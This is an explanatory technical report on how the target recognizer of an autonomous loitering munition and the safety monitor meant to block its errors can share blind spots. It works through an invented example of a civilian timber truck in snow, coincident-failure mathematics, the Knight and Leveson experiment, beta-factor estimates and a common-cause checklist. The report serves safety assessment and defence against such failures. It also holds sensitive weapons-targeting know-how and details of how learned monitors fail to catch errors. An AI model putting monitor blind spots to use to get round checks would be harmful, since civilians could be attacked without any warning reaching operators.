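# Shared blind spots in a weapon's target recognizer and the monitor meant to stop it

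## What the recognizer and the monitor do, and how both can miss the same thing

Automatic target recognition uses software to find objects of military interest in sensor data and name them. Work on radar images goes back nearly fifty years (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*), and the same task exists for thermal and ordinary cameras. To build a learned recognizer, engineers give a neural network many labelled images instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the ones supplied. Because recognizers make mistakes, a designer can add an inhibition monitor, a second component that blocks an engagement when there is reason to distrust the recognizer.

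The recognizer and the monitor may share a weakness. If the same gap in the training data affects both, the monitor may permit an attack in exactly the situations where the designer meant the monitor to prevent one.

### From an image to a label and a score

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it works in the dark, and it outputs a grid of numbers. Zhou and colleagues describe the classical three-step method for turning such a grid into a label. Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed this method for radar in 1993. Prescreening discards regions of the image that clearly contain no target. Discrimination separates real targets from natural clutter in the remaining regions. Classification then extracts features, which are measurable properties such as an outline or a pattern of bright points, and uses them to assign a class. Newer networks often do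 all three steps in one pass.

In a learned classifier the features are whatever the training procedure found useful. The last layer combines them into one number per class, $z_k$, and a common final step, the softmax, converts these into scores that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classes are "launcher", "other vehicle" and "background", and the last layer outputs 5, 1 and 0 for an object. The launcher score is then about 0.98, so the object passes if the designers set the engagement threshold at 0.9.

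The score of 0.98 should not be read as a 98% chance that the object is a launcher. As Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, the softmax only rescales numbers, and networks often give high scores to wrong answers. The scores for "launcher", "other vehicle" and "background" must also add up to one whatever the camera is pointing at, so an object unlike anything in the training images can still get a high score for "launcher".

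The label's reliability therefore depends on the conditions in which the recognizer is working. Its validated conditions are the targets, surroundings, weather and sensor states in which someone has tested and accepted it. Outside them, its accuracy can fall sharply. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a recognizer on the US Army's public thermal images of four types of vehicle in a desert, at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. On test images from those same distances, it reached 99.6% mean average precision, a measure that combines how many of the objects a model finds with how many of its detections are correct. At 3 kilometres, with the same vehicles in the same desert, it reached 37.7%. The T-72 tank scored highest, at 62.2%, while the civilian pickup truck scored 16.3%.

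The 99.6% came from an easy test. The dataset has a single one-minute video for each vehicle, distance and time of day, so the test frames came from the same recordings as the training frames. A vehicle at 3 kilometres also covers fewer pixels, so some of the drop would probably remain even if the recognizer had been trained on images from that distance. Still, the 99.6% was no useful guide to the recognizer's accuracy just half a kilometre farther away.

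### How a monitor blocks an engagement

Ferreira and colleagues define a safety monitor as a component that checks whether a system is violating a safety property and, if it is, triggers a corrective action. In a weapon, that action is to withhold permission. For example, the recognizer might label an object in a camera frame "launcher" with a score above its threshold. The monitor takes the same frame, the recognizer's internal numbers, or its output, and computes a separate number, such as a measure of how unusual the object looks, which it compares with a second threshold. The weapon's control logic goes ahead only if the recognizer's score is high enough and the monitor permits it. Otherwise, the weapon keeps searching or breaks off.

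Ideally the monitor would be simple and independent of the recognizer. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot whose monitor works this way, with no learned component. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the braking distance. They explain that this approach fails for perception because a laser cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle, and raw camera pixels do not directly show the difference either. The monitor therefore has to watch the learned function itself. Their examples come from robots and cars, but the point applies to weapons with little adjustment, since no simple sensor can identify a rocket launcher. This is a large part of why monitors depend on the recognizer's data, sensor or internal features.

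Once the recognizer has labelled something a target, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Monitor permits | Monitor blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognizer right** | Valid engagement | False inhibition |
| **Recognizer wrong** | Miss, and so a false engagement | Error caught |

A false inhibition occurs when the monitor blocks a valid engagement. A miss occurs when it fails to stop a recognizer error. A miss leads to a false engagement, an attack on something that is not a valid target, unless an operator intervenes or the attack is averted by luck. The monitor's coverage is the share of recognizer errors it blocks. A monitor that blocks everything has perfect coverage but makes the weapon useless, so designers have to set a threshold that balances misses against false inhibitions.

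The table leaves out real launchers that the recognizer labels as ordinary trucks. A monitor that can only block does nothing for those.

The false inhibitions in the top right cell can come from a monitor that is working as designed. Many monitors look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. But a recognizer may well label a strange-looking launcher correctly, and a monitor that then blocks it has produced a false inhibition. A recognizer can also be wrong about an input that looks normal. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want engineers to grade monitors on the wrong outputs they catch rather than the unusual inputs they flag.

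### The timber truck

The following example is invented. A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, searches it with sensors and dives into a target. The one in this example uses a thermal camera to look for truck-mounted rocket launchers. Its developers collected images of launchers, buses, tankers, farm vehicles and some timber trucks, by day and by night but only in the dry season. In these images, the logs on a timber truck are about as warm as the warm soil behind them and hardly show, so the truck looks like any flatbed. The developers trained the recognizer on these images and then used the same images to fit the monitor, which measures how far a new object's features are from those of the vehicles in the images and blocks the engagement if the distance is too great. Both components do well on further dry-season images.

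Then it snows, and a civilian timber truck comes down a forest road. Against the cold ground, its logs now stand out as a stack of long, parallel, warm bars behind a hot engine. In the training images, only launchers looked like that, so the recognizer outputs "launcher" with a high score. The monitor permits the engagement because the hot engine, long chassis and parallel bars are all close to what the collection contains.

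The details are made up, but thermal images do behave roughly this way. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-heated structures as the cues that reveal a vehicle, and a timber truck has several of these. Safdar and colleagues note that weather and temperature change the contrast between a vehicle and its background, and that time of day also changes the image. The same object can therefore look different against a new background.

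The monitor can treat a timber truck in snow as familiar, despite never having been shown one, if the network hasn't learned the features that set it apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a small experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs. A standard monitoring method, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, should have flagged the dogs as unfamiliar. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Training had never required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network hadn't learned any, and the dogs' features fell among those of the cats. Similarly, the dry-season images in the invented munition never required a feature that distinguishes logs from launch tubes.

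The same researchers also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real monitor could not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even this classifier did not separate the two cleanly on the harder image sets. A better threshold would therefore not have fixed the monitor, because the features had already lost some of the information needed to tell the images apart. The experiments used everyday photographs, not thermal images of vehicles, so they support the mechanism but don't show how often it would occur in weapons.

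The "familiarity hypothesis", the starting point for *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), holds that existing novelty detection methods detect a new kind of object by the absence of familiar features, not the presence of unfamiliar ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) links this to consistent failures on objects whose novelty lies in features that the network does not capture. The timber truck has every familiar feature of a launcher, and its new features (bark, stakes, the cut ends of logs) do not enter the calculation.

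Some monitors would detect the snow. Ferreira and colleagues report that traditional image statistics detect changes in weather and lighting well, but are poor at detecting subtler changes such as a new class of object. A monitor that uses these statistics would stop the attack on the timber truck. It might also block every engagement of a real launcher until the thaw, and whether that is acceptable depends on the weapon's use. The monitor in the example measures only the object, not the ground around it, which is reasonable if the aim is to avoid false inhibitions.

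Training the recognizer and the monitor on the same images does not guarantee that they will make the same errors. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks with the same training data do not necessarily learn the same features. A separately trained monitor might happen to pick up on the stakes that hold the logs, but the designer has no grounds to count on it.

### Common causes, common modes and coincidences

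Engineers have worried about shared failures since long before neural networks, but their terms are still not fully settled. The online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defines common cause failures (2015) as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. Its entry on common mode failures (2024) requires only that different items fail in the same way, possibly from different causes. An older entry on common mode failure (2014), taken from the International Atomic Energy Agency, requires both the same manner of failure and a single event or cause.

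In this report, a common cause is something both components share, such as a data gap or a sensor, that makes them both fail. A common-mode failure occurs when both components fail on the same occasion and in the same way, usually because of a common cause. In the timber truck example, the common cause is the lack of snow in the image collection, and the common-mode failure is that both components err towards attack.

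A common cause can also have a harmless result. Suppose a dip in the supply voltage freezes the recognizer on its last output, "launcher", and makes the monitor restart in a state that blocks everything. The dip has disabled both components, but no attack follows because they failed in different ways.

Suppose instead that the recognizer mislabels the timber truck and, at the same moment, a random memory fault flips the monitor's output from "block" to "permit". The driver still dies, but the two failures are unrelated, and if each is rare, the two together are much rarer. The data gap can cause the same double failure for one timber truck after another while there is snow on the ground.

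### Why the error gives no warning

A disagreement between the recognizer and the monitor gives someone a reason to look again, but here they agree. An operator, if there is one, sees a launcher label, a high score and no warning from the monitor, just as in a correct engagement. The weapon's log will also contain the same entries as it would after a correct engagement.

The monitor's permission is evidence for the recognizer's label only to the extent that the monitor would have blocked a wrong one. In the validated conditions, their agreement may confirm the label. But for a timber truck in snow, the monitor gives permission whether the label is right or wrong, so its permission adds no evidence. The pair can even be worse than the recognizer alone if the operator spends less time studying a label because the monitor has checked it.

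### Public knowledge of monitors in fielded weapons

There is very little public evidence about the recognizers and monitors in fielded weapons. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examined 24 loitering munitions through public sources. For most of these weapons, the safeguard manufacturers advertise is a person who authorizes the strike, watches over a datalink and can call off the attack if the situation changes. The study found references to AI for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2, and reports that the limits of open-source data fundamentally affect what anyone can conclude about human control. In the companion volume, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), Watts and Bode add that they cannot tell whether armed forces have fielded the automated features described in the brochures.

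The catalogue records some automatic aborts. According to media reports, Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which attacks radars, can break off and resume circling if the radar switches off. Operators can program the Israeli Harpy NG to attack a secondary target or ditch in a set area if it cannot find its assigned target. These fixed rules respond to a missing signal or target, so they offer no protection when the weapon has found something and misidentified it.

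That survey is now more than three years old, and learned recognition has spread since. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Russia puts a civilian computing module, the Jetson Orin, into several types of strike weapons with machine vision. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), citing an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that a drone with autonomous targeting killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and it selected a target by itself on its final approach. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognize propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building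 and exploded there, so the deaths are not evidence of a recognizer error.

Researchers also told the newspaper that they had read unencrypted data from a recovered module, including images of the terrain and code that listed the categories of object to attack. The Insider doesn't mention a monitor, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because a monitor can be a few lines of code and a press report has no particular reason to describe them.

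Bode and Watts want states to release more technical detail about human control over these weapons. Judging a monitor would also require knowing which images were used to develop each component, which sensor feeds each one, and how often the monitor stopped the weapon when the recognizer was wrong. None of these accounts gives this information for any fielded weapon.

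## Calculating how much protection the monitor adds

Multiplying a recognizer's error rate by the share of errors its monitor lets through gives the rate of false engagements only if the monitor is no worse than usual when the recognizer errs. If the recognizer mislabels about one non-target in 100 and the monitor lets through about one error in 20, the result is one false engagement in 2,000 encounters. But the monitor is much worse than usual when the recognizer mislabels timber trucks in snow, so false engagements are far more common than that.

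Multiplying the components' failure rates is attractive because a team could test each component to a modest standard and avoid most of the testing needed to show that the whole system is reliable. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the mathematics of backup software, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) calculate that a team needs about 4,600 failure-free trials to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000 uses.

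### The joint failure rate

Let an encounter be one occasion on which the recognizer examines something that is not a valid target. If no operator steps in, a false engagement happens when the recognizer errs and the monitor misses the error. The probability of both is

$$P(\text{errs and misses}) = P(\text{errs}) \times P(\text{misses} \mid \text{errs})$$

where the bar means "given that". This holds for any two components. Independence is the further assumption that $P(\text{misses} \mid \text{errs})$ equals $P(\text{misses})$, the monitor's average miss rate over all encounters.

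The two miss rates come from different tests. To estimate $P(\text{misses})$, an engineer can label every non-target in a test set "launcher" and count how often the monitor would permit the attack. The estimate of $P(\text{misses} \mid \text{errs})$, the rate that matters, uses only the non-targets that the recognizer itself mislabels. A good recognizer mislabels few, so this estimate needs a much larger test set.

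In these terms, the monitor's coverage is $1 - P(\text{misses} \mid \text{errs})$. The coincident-failure ratio compares the real rate of joint failure with the rate that multiplication predicts:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{errs and misses})}{P(\text{errs}) \times P(\text{misses})} = \frac{P(\text{misses} \mid \text{errs})}{P(\text{misses})}$$

If the two components fail independently, the ratio is 1. At a ratio of 10, they fail together ten times as often as we would expect from multiplying their average failure rates.

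### The munition in snow

Here are some invented rates for the loitering munition, in encounters with non-targets.

| | Share of encounters | Recognizer errs | Monitor misses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 98% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.006% |
| **Snow** | 2% | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| **Average** | | 1.0% | 4.7% | 0.73% |

Each average weights the two conditions by how common they are. The recognizer's average, for instance, is 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 40%, or just under 1%. Multiplying the two averages gives a predicted false engagement rate of 0.047%, or about one in 2,100 encounters. The true rate, from the last column, is about one in 138.

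Without the monitor, the false-engagement rate would be about one in 100. So a monitor that misses fewer than 5% of errors on average has a coverage of only 27%, and the coincident-failure ratio is about 15. More than 99% of the false engagements happen in snow.

The last column multiplies within each row, so it assumes that failures are independent within each condition. That is probably too optimistic. Snow encounters include buses and tankers as well as timber trucks, and the recognizer and the monitor may well fail on the same vehicles. Littlewood and colleagues generally expect this, because a narrow class of inputs tends to cause similar problems for both components, and they treat this kind of calculation as the best claim anyone could make for a pair. The snow row can't get much worse, since the monitor already misses 90%. If it missed every error the recognizer made in snow, the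 figure would rise from one in 138 to one in 124.

Now give the monitor the same averages but move its blind spot. It misses 90% of errors in some other 2% of encounters, perhaps in fog, where the recognizer does as well as it ordinarily does. In snow the monitor misses only its ordinary 3%. The joint rate is then

$$0.96 \times 0.002 \times 0.03 + 0.02 \times 0.4 \times 0.03 + 0.02 \times 0.002 \times 0.9 = 0.00033$$

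or one in about 3,000. This is better than independence, because the monitor is at its best when the recognizer is at its worst.

| | False engagements | Coverage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No monitor** | 1 in 100 | 0% | – |
| **Same blind spot** | 1 in 138 | 27% | 15 |
| **Independent failures** | 1 in 2,100 | 95% | 1 |
| **Different blind spots** | 1 in 3,000 | 97% | 0.7 |

The last three rows describe monitors with the same average miss rate. A buyer who saw only this average on a datasheet could not tell which monitor it described. Retraining could also move a recognizer and its monitor from one row to another without changing either one's average.

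The average can even rank monitors in the wrong order. Imagine one that ignores its input and blocks half of all engagements at random. It misses 50% of errors, more than ten times the average of the monitor that is blind in snow, yet it allows only one false engagement in about 200 encounters. (It also blocks half of all valid engagements, so nobody should build it.)

A designer who focuses on lowering the average miss rate may also improve the monitor in the wrong conditions. Suppose engineers cut the monitor's misses in ordinary encounters from 3% to 0.3%. The monitor's average miss rate falls by more than half, from 4.7% to 2.1%, but the munition still makes one false engagement in about 139 encounters. If they instead halve the misses in snow, from 90% to 45%, the average changes little, but false engagements drop to one in about 273 encounters.

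All of these figures depend on where and when the weapon is used. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a product's reliability is specific to the environment it is used in, and the 2% of encounters that happen in snow might be a yearly average. If snow makes up 10% of encounters, the munition attacks about one in 28 of the non-targets it examines. In a week when every encounter happens in snow, it attacks 36 of every 100.

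The coincident-failure ratio, by contrast, falls as snow becomes more common. It drops from 15 to about 7 when snow makes up 10% of encounters, and to exactly 1 when every encounter is in snow, because both average failure rates are then very high and multiplying them gives the correct joint rate. A low ratio therefore means only that multiplying the averages gives a fair estimate of the joint rate, and the pair may still be unsafe.

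### Why separate development is not enough

The best-known argument against relying on separate teams, working without talking to each other, to avoid shared blind spots is in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985). Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of these programs that fail on it, which later writers call the difficulty of the input.

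Pick two programs at random. On a given input $x$ they fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure rate is the average of $\theta^2$ over all inputs, and by the definition of variance

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where $E$ stands for the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The first term is what multiplication gives. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so even perfectly separate development produces programs that fail together more often than independence predicts. When one program fails, that is evidence that the input was a hard one, and the other program had to deal with the same input.

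The effect can be large. In a made-up case with five possible inputs, Littlewood and colleagues get an average failure rate of 0.58% for one program and a 0.37% chance that both fail together. Multiplying the two programs' average failure rates would have given 0.0034%.

The argument extends to trained networks if a population of training runs replaces the population of programmers. An engineer could train the munition's recognizer many times, from different random starting points and on different samples of the dry-season images. The share of these recognizers that err on $x$ would then be $\theta(x)$, which would presumably be high for a timber truck in snow.

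A monitor does a different job from a recognizer, though, and what is hard for one need not be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller's 1989 extension, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allows for this by giving each development method its own difficulty function. With $\theta_R$ for the recognizer and $\theta_M$ for the monitor,

$$P(\text{errs and misses}) = E[\theta_R]\,E[\theta_M] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_R, \theta_M)$$

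The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. The formula also works for one particular pair if the two functions are that pair's failure rates in each condition and the failures are independent within each condition. For the munition, the product of the averages is 0.0005. The shared snow problem adds a covariance of 0.0068, about 14 times that product. If the monitor's blind spot is in a condition other than snow, the covariance is −0.0001.

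So a designer can in principle make two systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but may not be able to count on it. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from a large programming experiment and a negative one in data from another, in which researchers had planted errors. They call the second case rather contrived, and in 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

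They also warn that if the second development method is much worse than the first, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two components built by the better method. Most of these results concern averages over everything a method might have produced, but a weapon contains one particular recognizer and one particular monitor, so someone has to measure that pair in tests.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

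The programming experiment that found the positive correlation is the classic test of independence. It concerned N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the versions vote on the answer. The method was always expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again.

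In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at their universities, the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of one program without discussing it among themselves. The task was a simple anti-missile problem from an aerospace company. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks them against fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

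Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. The researchers used a different set for each version, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 such inputs, so the coincident-failure ratio was about 10. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

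Shared teaching does not explain this, since the common faults they had analysed all involved versions from both universities. They judged that the specification does not explain it either. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the task. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

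That last fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did. If the second version had been a recognizer and the first its monitor, coverage of this fault would have been zero. With the roles reversed, it would have been 84%. The two versions share the same 37 failures either way, but coverage depends on whether the monitor's blind spot contains the recognizer's or lies inside it.

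The extra versions still helped a lot. According to figures the two researchers published later, a single version failed in 0.07% of cases on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed in 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about 0.0001%. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

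### The dispute

The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Nearly five years after the first publication, Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The account below relies on that reply, so it gives the critics' case as Knight and Leveson chose to quote it.

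The critics said their own results differed. In a UCLA study of six versions, the team removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make versions fail on the same input. They also found no sign that the UCLA team had tested whether failures were independent. This part of the reply seems right, and it applies to monitors too. Different code or architectures are weak evidence that a recognizer and a monitor will fail on different trucks.

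The critics also called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow diversity. Knight and Leveson reply that the average failure rate was 0.0007, lower than any rate published for the UCLA experiments, and that the critics' much longer specification itself restricted diversity by prescribing algorithms. They more or less concede the point about size but say it applies to both sides, since all of the programs were tiny by industrial standards.

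The strongest evidence in the reply is a replication by a group led by NASA's Dave Eckhardt, who helped develop the theory above. The group tested 20 versions from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group.

One of Joseph's objections applies more strongly to weapons than to the original experiment. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when versions make similar errors at the same time, so the experiment should not have counted every case of versions failing together as a system failure. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no output has also failed. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, but a munition that does nothing has usually not harmed anyone. The failures that matter for a recognizer and monitor are those in which both err towards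 attack. The experiment counted a version as failing if any of 241 results, most of them intermediate, was wrong, so its ratio of 10 does not predict the ratio for a weapon.

The researchers limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. Their finding is still relevant to other systems, because capable people working separately failed on the same inputs far too often for anyone to assume independence without checking.

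### Joint failures in neural networks

The available evidence suggests that neural networks, like hand-written Pascal programs, do not fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested redundant networks and found their errors too strongly correlated to be independent. The researchers then changed the training procedure to make the two networks' errors less correlated. Lowering the correlation to about 0.5 raised the pair's joint accuracy, which had been about 93.5%, by almost one percentage point. So training can reduce the dependence, but in this case a lot of it remained.

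In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) used real-world data to simulate several models running side by side. They found that correlated errors were widespread and that the combined risk was especially large when models shared an algorithm, training data or a foundation model (a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to particular tasks).

Making the recognizer and the monitor more accurate may not reduce the share of their errors that overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found that more accurate models did so more often. Two better models will still make fewer errors in total, but an estimate that reuses the correlation measured on an older, weaker pair could understate how much the remaining errors overlap.

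None of these studies paired a recognizer with a monitor. A monitor's failures might overlap less with the recognizer's than a second recognizer's would, because the monitor has a different task. They might overlap more if the monitor uses features taken directly from the recognizer. The studies justify assuming a positive correlation by default, but they don't provide a value to use in the formula.

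### The beta factor

Safety engineers often have to estimate common-cause failures before they have any data on joint failures. They usually use the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems.

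The model splits a component's failures into those that happen independently and those that come from a common cause. Beta ($\beta$) is the share that come from a common cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every component in the group. For two identical components that each fail with probability $Q$, the joint failure rate is then roughly

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx [(1-\beta)Q]^2 + \beta Q$$

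With $Q$ at 1% and beta at 5%, this gives 0.059%, compared with 0.01% under independence. Even a small beta accounts for most of the result, because the common-cause term is proportional to $Q$ and the independent term is proportional to $Q^2$.

Engineers can choose beta using expert judgement, operating data or a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the IEC 61508 checklist in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The checklist's 37 questions cover matters such as physical separation, staff training and environmental testing, and the answers lead to a beta between 1% and 10% for sensors and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that processes their signals. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores look somewhat arbitrary.

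The original model is even harder to apply to a recognizer and monitor, because it is for identical components and these two do different jobs. In the munition example, joint failures in snow make up 72% of the recognizer's failures but only 15% of the monitor's, so no single beta fits both. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that replaces the two failure rates with their geometric mean, here about 2.2%. With that mean and a beta of 10%, the top of the checklist's range for sensors, the formula predicts one false engagement in about 390 encounters, but the true figure was one in 138.

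Beta also can't be negative. At zero, the formula gives the independent result of one in about 2,100, so it can't represent the pair with different blind spots, which achieved one in 3,000. Even if a designer deliberately made the monitor strong where the recognizer is weak, the formula could not give a better result than independence.

The most serious problem is that a single beta has to cover every operating condition. A pressure sensor may fail because its housing corrodes, regardless of the pressure it is measuring. But software fails when operating conditions activate a hidden defect, according to *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022). A recognizer trained without images of snow has roughly this kind of defect. How often the defect matters depends on the weather, so a beta estimated over a dry summer would be useless in a snowy winter.

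The usual engineering defences also work less well here. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that technical measures can often deal with the common causes of hardware and software faults. For performance insufficiencies, where a component works as built but isn't good enough, it says designers can often reduce the influence of common factors but not entirely eliminate it. The framework is about cars, but a recognizer with no snow in its training data is a clear example of performance insufficiency. Separate power supplies for the recognizer and the monitor would improve the checklist score but would not protect the driver of the timber truck.

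Shorthill and colleagues tried to adapt the method to software in nuclear power plants, for which there is little operating data. They gave more weight to human interaction and software diversity, replaced the question about physical separation with one about how similar the inputs are, and widened the range of beta to 0.001–0.999. These changes are sensible, and the question about inputs is the right one to ask about a monitor that receives the same camera frame as the recognizer. But the scores still rest on expert judgement, and the method still assumes identical components.

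For a weapon, it makes more sense to measure both components in each condition, as in the table for snow, and count their joint failures directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems with extremely low failure rates, such as flight controls. A rate of one in 138 is much higher than those, and a few thousand test encounters would easily reveal it, provided they included snow.

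## Listing what the recognizer and the monitor have in common

A count of joint failures covers only the conditions that someone thought to test, and the munition's developers had no particular reason to think of winter. They would have had one if they had done a common-cause analysis, in which an engineer lists everything the two components share, works out how each shared thing could make both err towards attack, and looks for the conditions in which that would happen.

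### The procedure

Civil aviation has a well-developed version of this analysis. Its rules for large aircraft forbid any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, written by experts from the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities, explains that no common cause may therefore affect both a component and whatever is supposed to contain its failure. These causes include human mistakes at any stage from requirements to maintenance, so by the same logic they would include a gap in an image collection.

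*Common cause analysis of the air supply system* (Kazula, 2024) sets out the steps for analysing common modes in an aircraft engine powered by fuel cells. Engineers draw up a checklist of possible common modes, decide how rare each must be, compare the design with the checklist, then change the design and record what they did. Kazula warns that the method needs detailed knowledge of the system and cannot guarantee that engineers will find every common mode. His example entries include humidity, vibration, installation errors and software errors, but not training data. Engineers can use the same steps for a weapon, but they need to add entries to the checklist.

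For a recognizer and a monitor, the work could go like this:

1. Trace each component's output back to everything that shaped it, including data, tools, documents and people.
2. Mark whatever appears in both traces. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open automotive software project, counts a software library as shared only if both a function and its safety mechanism use it, which helps to keep the list short.
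3. For each marked item, write down a condition in which it would cause trouble, and which way each component would then err. If the monitor would block, the item is less urgent.
4. Create that condition, in the field or the laboratory, and count how often both components err.
5. Separate the item, exclude the condition from the validated conditions, or record why the risk is acceptable.

If the cause of a joint failure is unclear, the engineers can change one shared item for the monitor alone, such as its image collection, and count the joint failures again. If there are fewer, that item was probably part of the cause.

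### What goes on the checklist

The camera and its preprocessing software come first because the recognizer and the monitor get all their input from them. If the software freezes on an old frame, both can end up processing an image of a vehicle that has already driven away. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen and delayed frames among the software faults that corrupt data before a car combines its sensors' data. It also warns that an outside disturbance acting on a worn sensor can produce symptoms that look like normal variation in the scene. Engineers can expose such faults by feeding in old frames or dirtying the lens and checking whether the monitor blocks the weapon.

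A gap in the training images can mislead both components, as the missing snow did. To find gaps, engineers can sort the images by season, distance, background and vehicle type, and look for combinations with few or no images.

Wrong labels are harder to spot. Suppose the annotators mistook some mobile cranes for launchers. The recognizer learns to classify cranes as launchers, and a monitor fitted to the same labels treats a crane as a typical launcher. A test that uses labels from the same annotators then marks the mistake as correct. New labels would reveal the mistake if they came from records of which vehicles were in front of the camera.

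If the recognizer and the monitor both learned from simulated images, both may depend on something that is true only in the simulator, such as every engine being equally hot. Engineers can check for this by recreating a few real scenes in the simulator and comparing their errors on the real and simulated versions.

The teams building the recognizer and the monitor may also start from the same foundation model. Both components may then miss the distinctions that model fails to capture. Their documentation may not mention the shared model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published link between them. An engineer should therefore compare the components' errors as well as their documentation.

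The images used to set the thresholds can cause errors even if the training images were good. Cold weather might raise the recognizer's scores and lower the monitor's measure of unusualness, so that thresholds chosen in summer are both too permissive in winter. To detect this, engineers should keep the thresholds fixed and calculate the error rates separately for each condition.

Both teams also work from the same written definition of the validated conditions. If that definition is "rural roads, by day and night", it neither includes nor excludes snow, so both components can pass every test it requires without being tested in snow. One remedy is to give the document to someone who knows the region but not the project, ask them to list scenes it allows, and check whether the developers have images of each.

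A shared processor and power supply are the easiest items to test. Engineers can overload the processor, heat it and lower the voltage, and see which way each component fails. The weapon should treat a monitor that stops responding as one that blocks firing.

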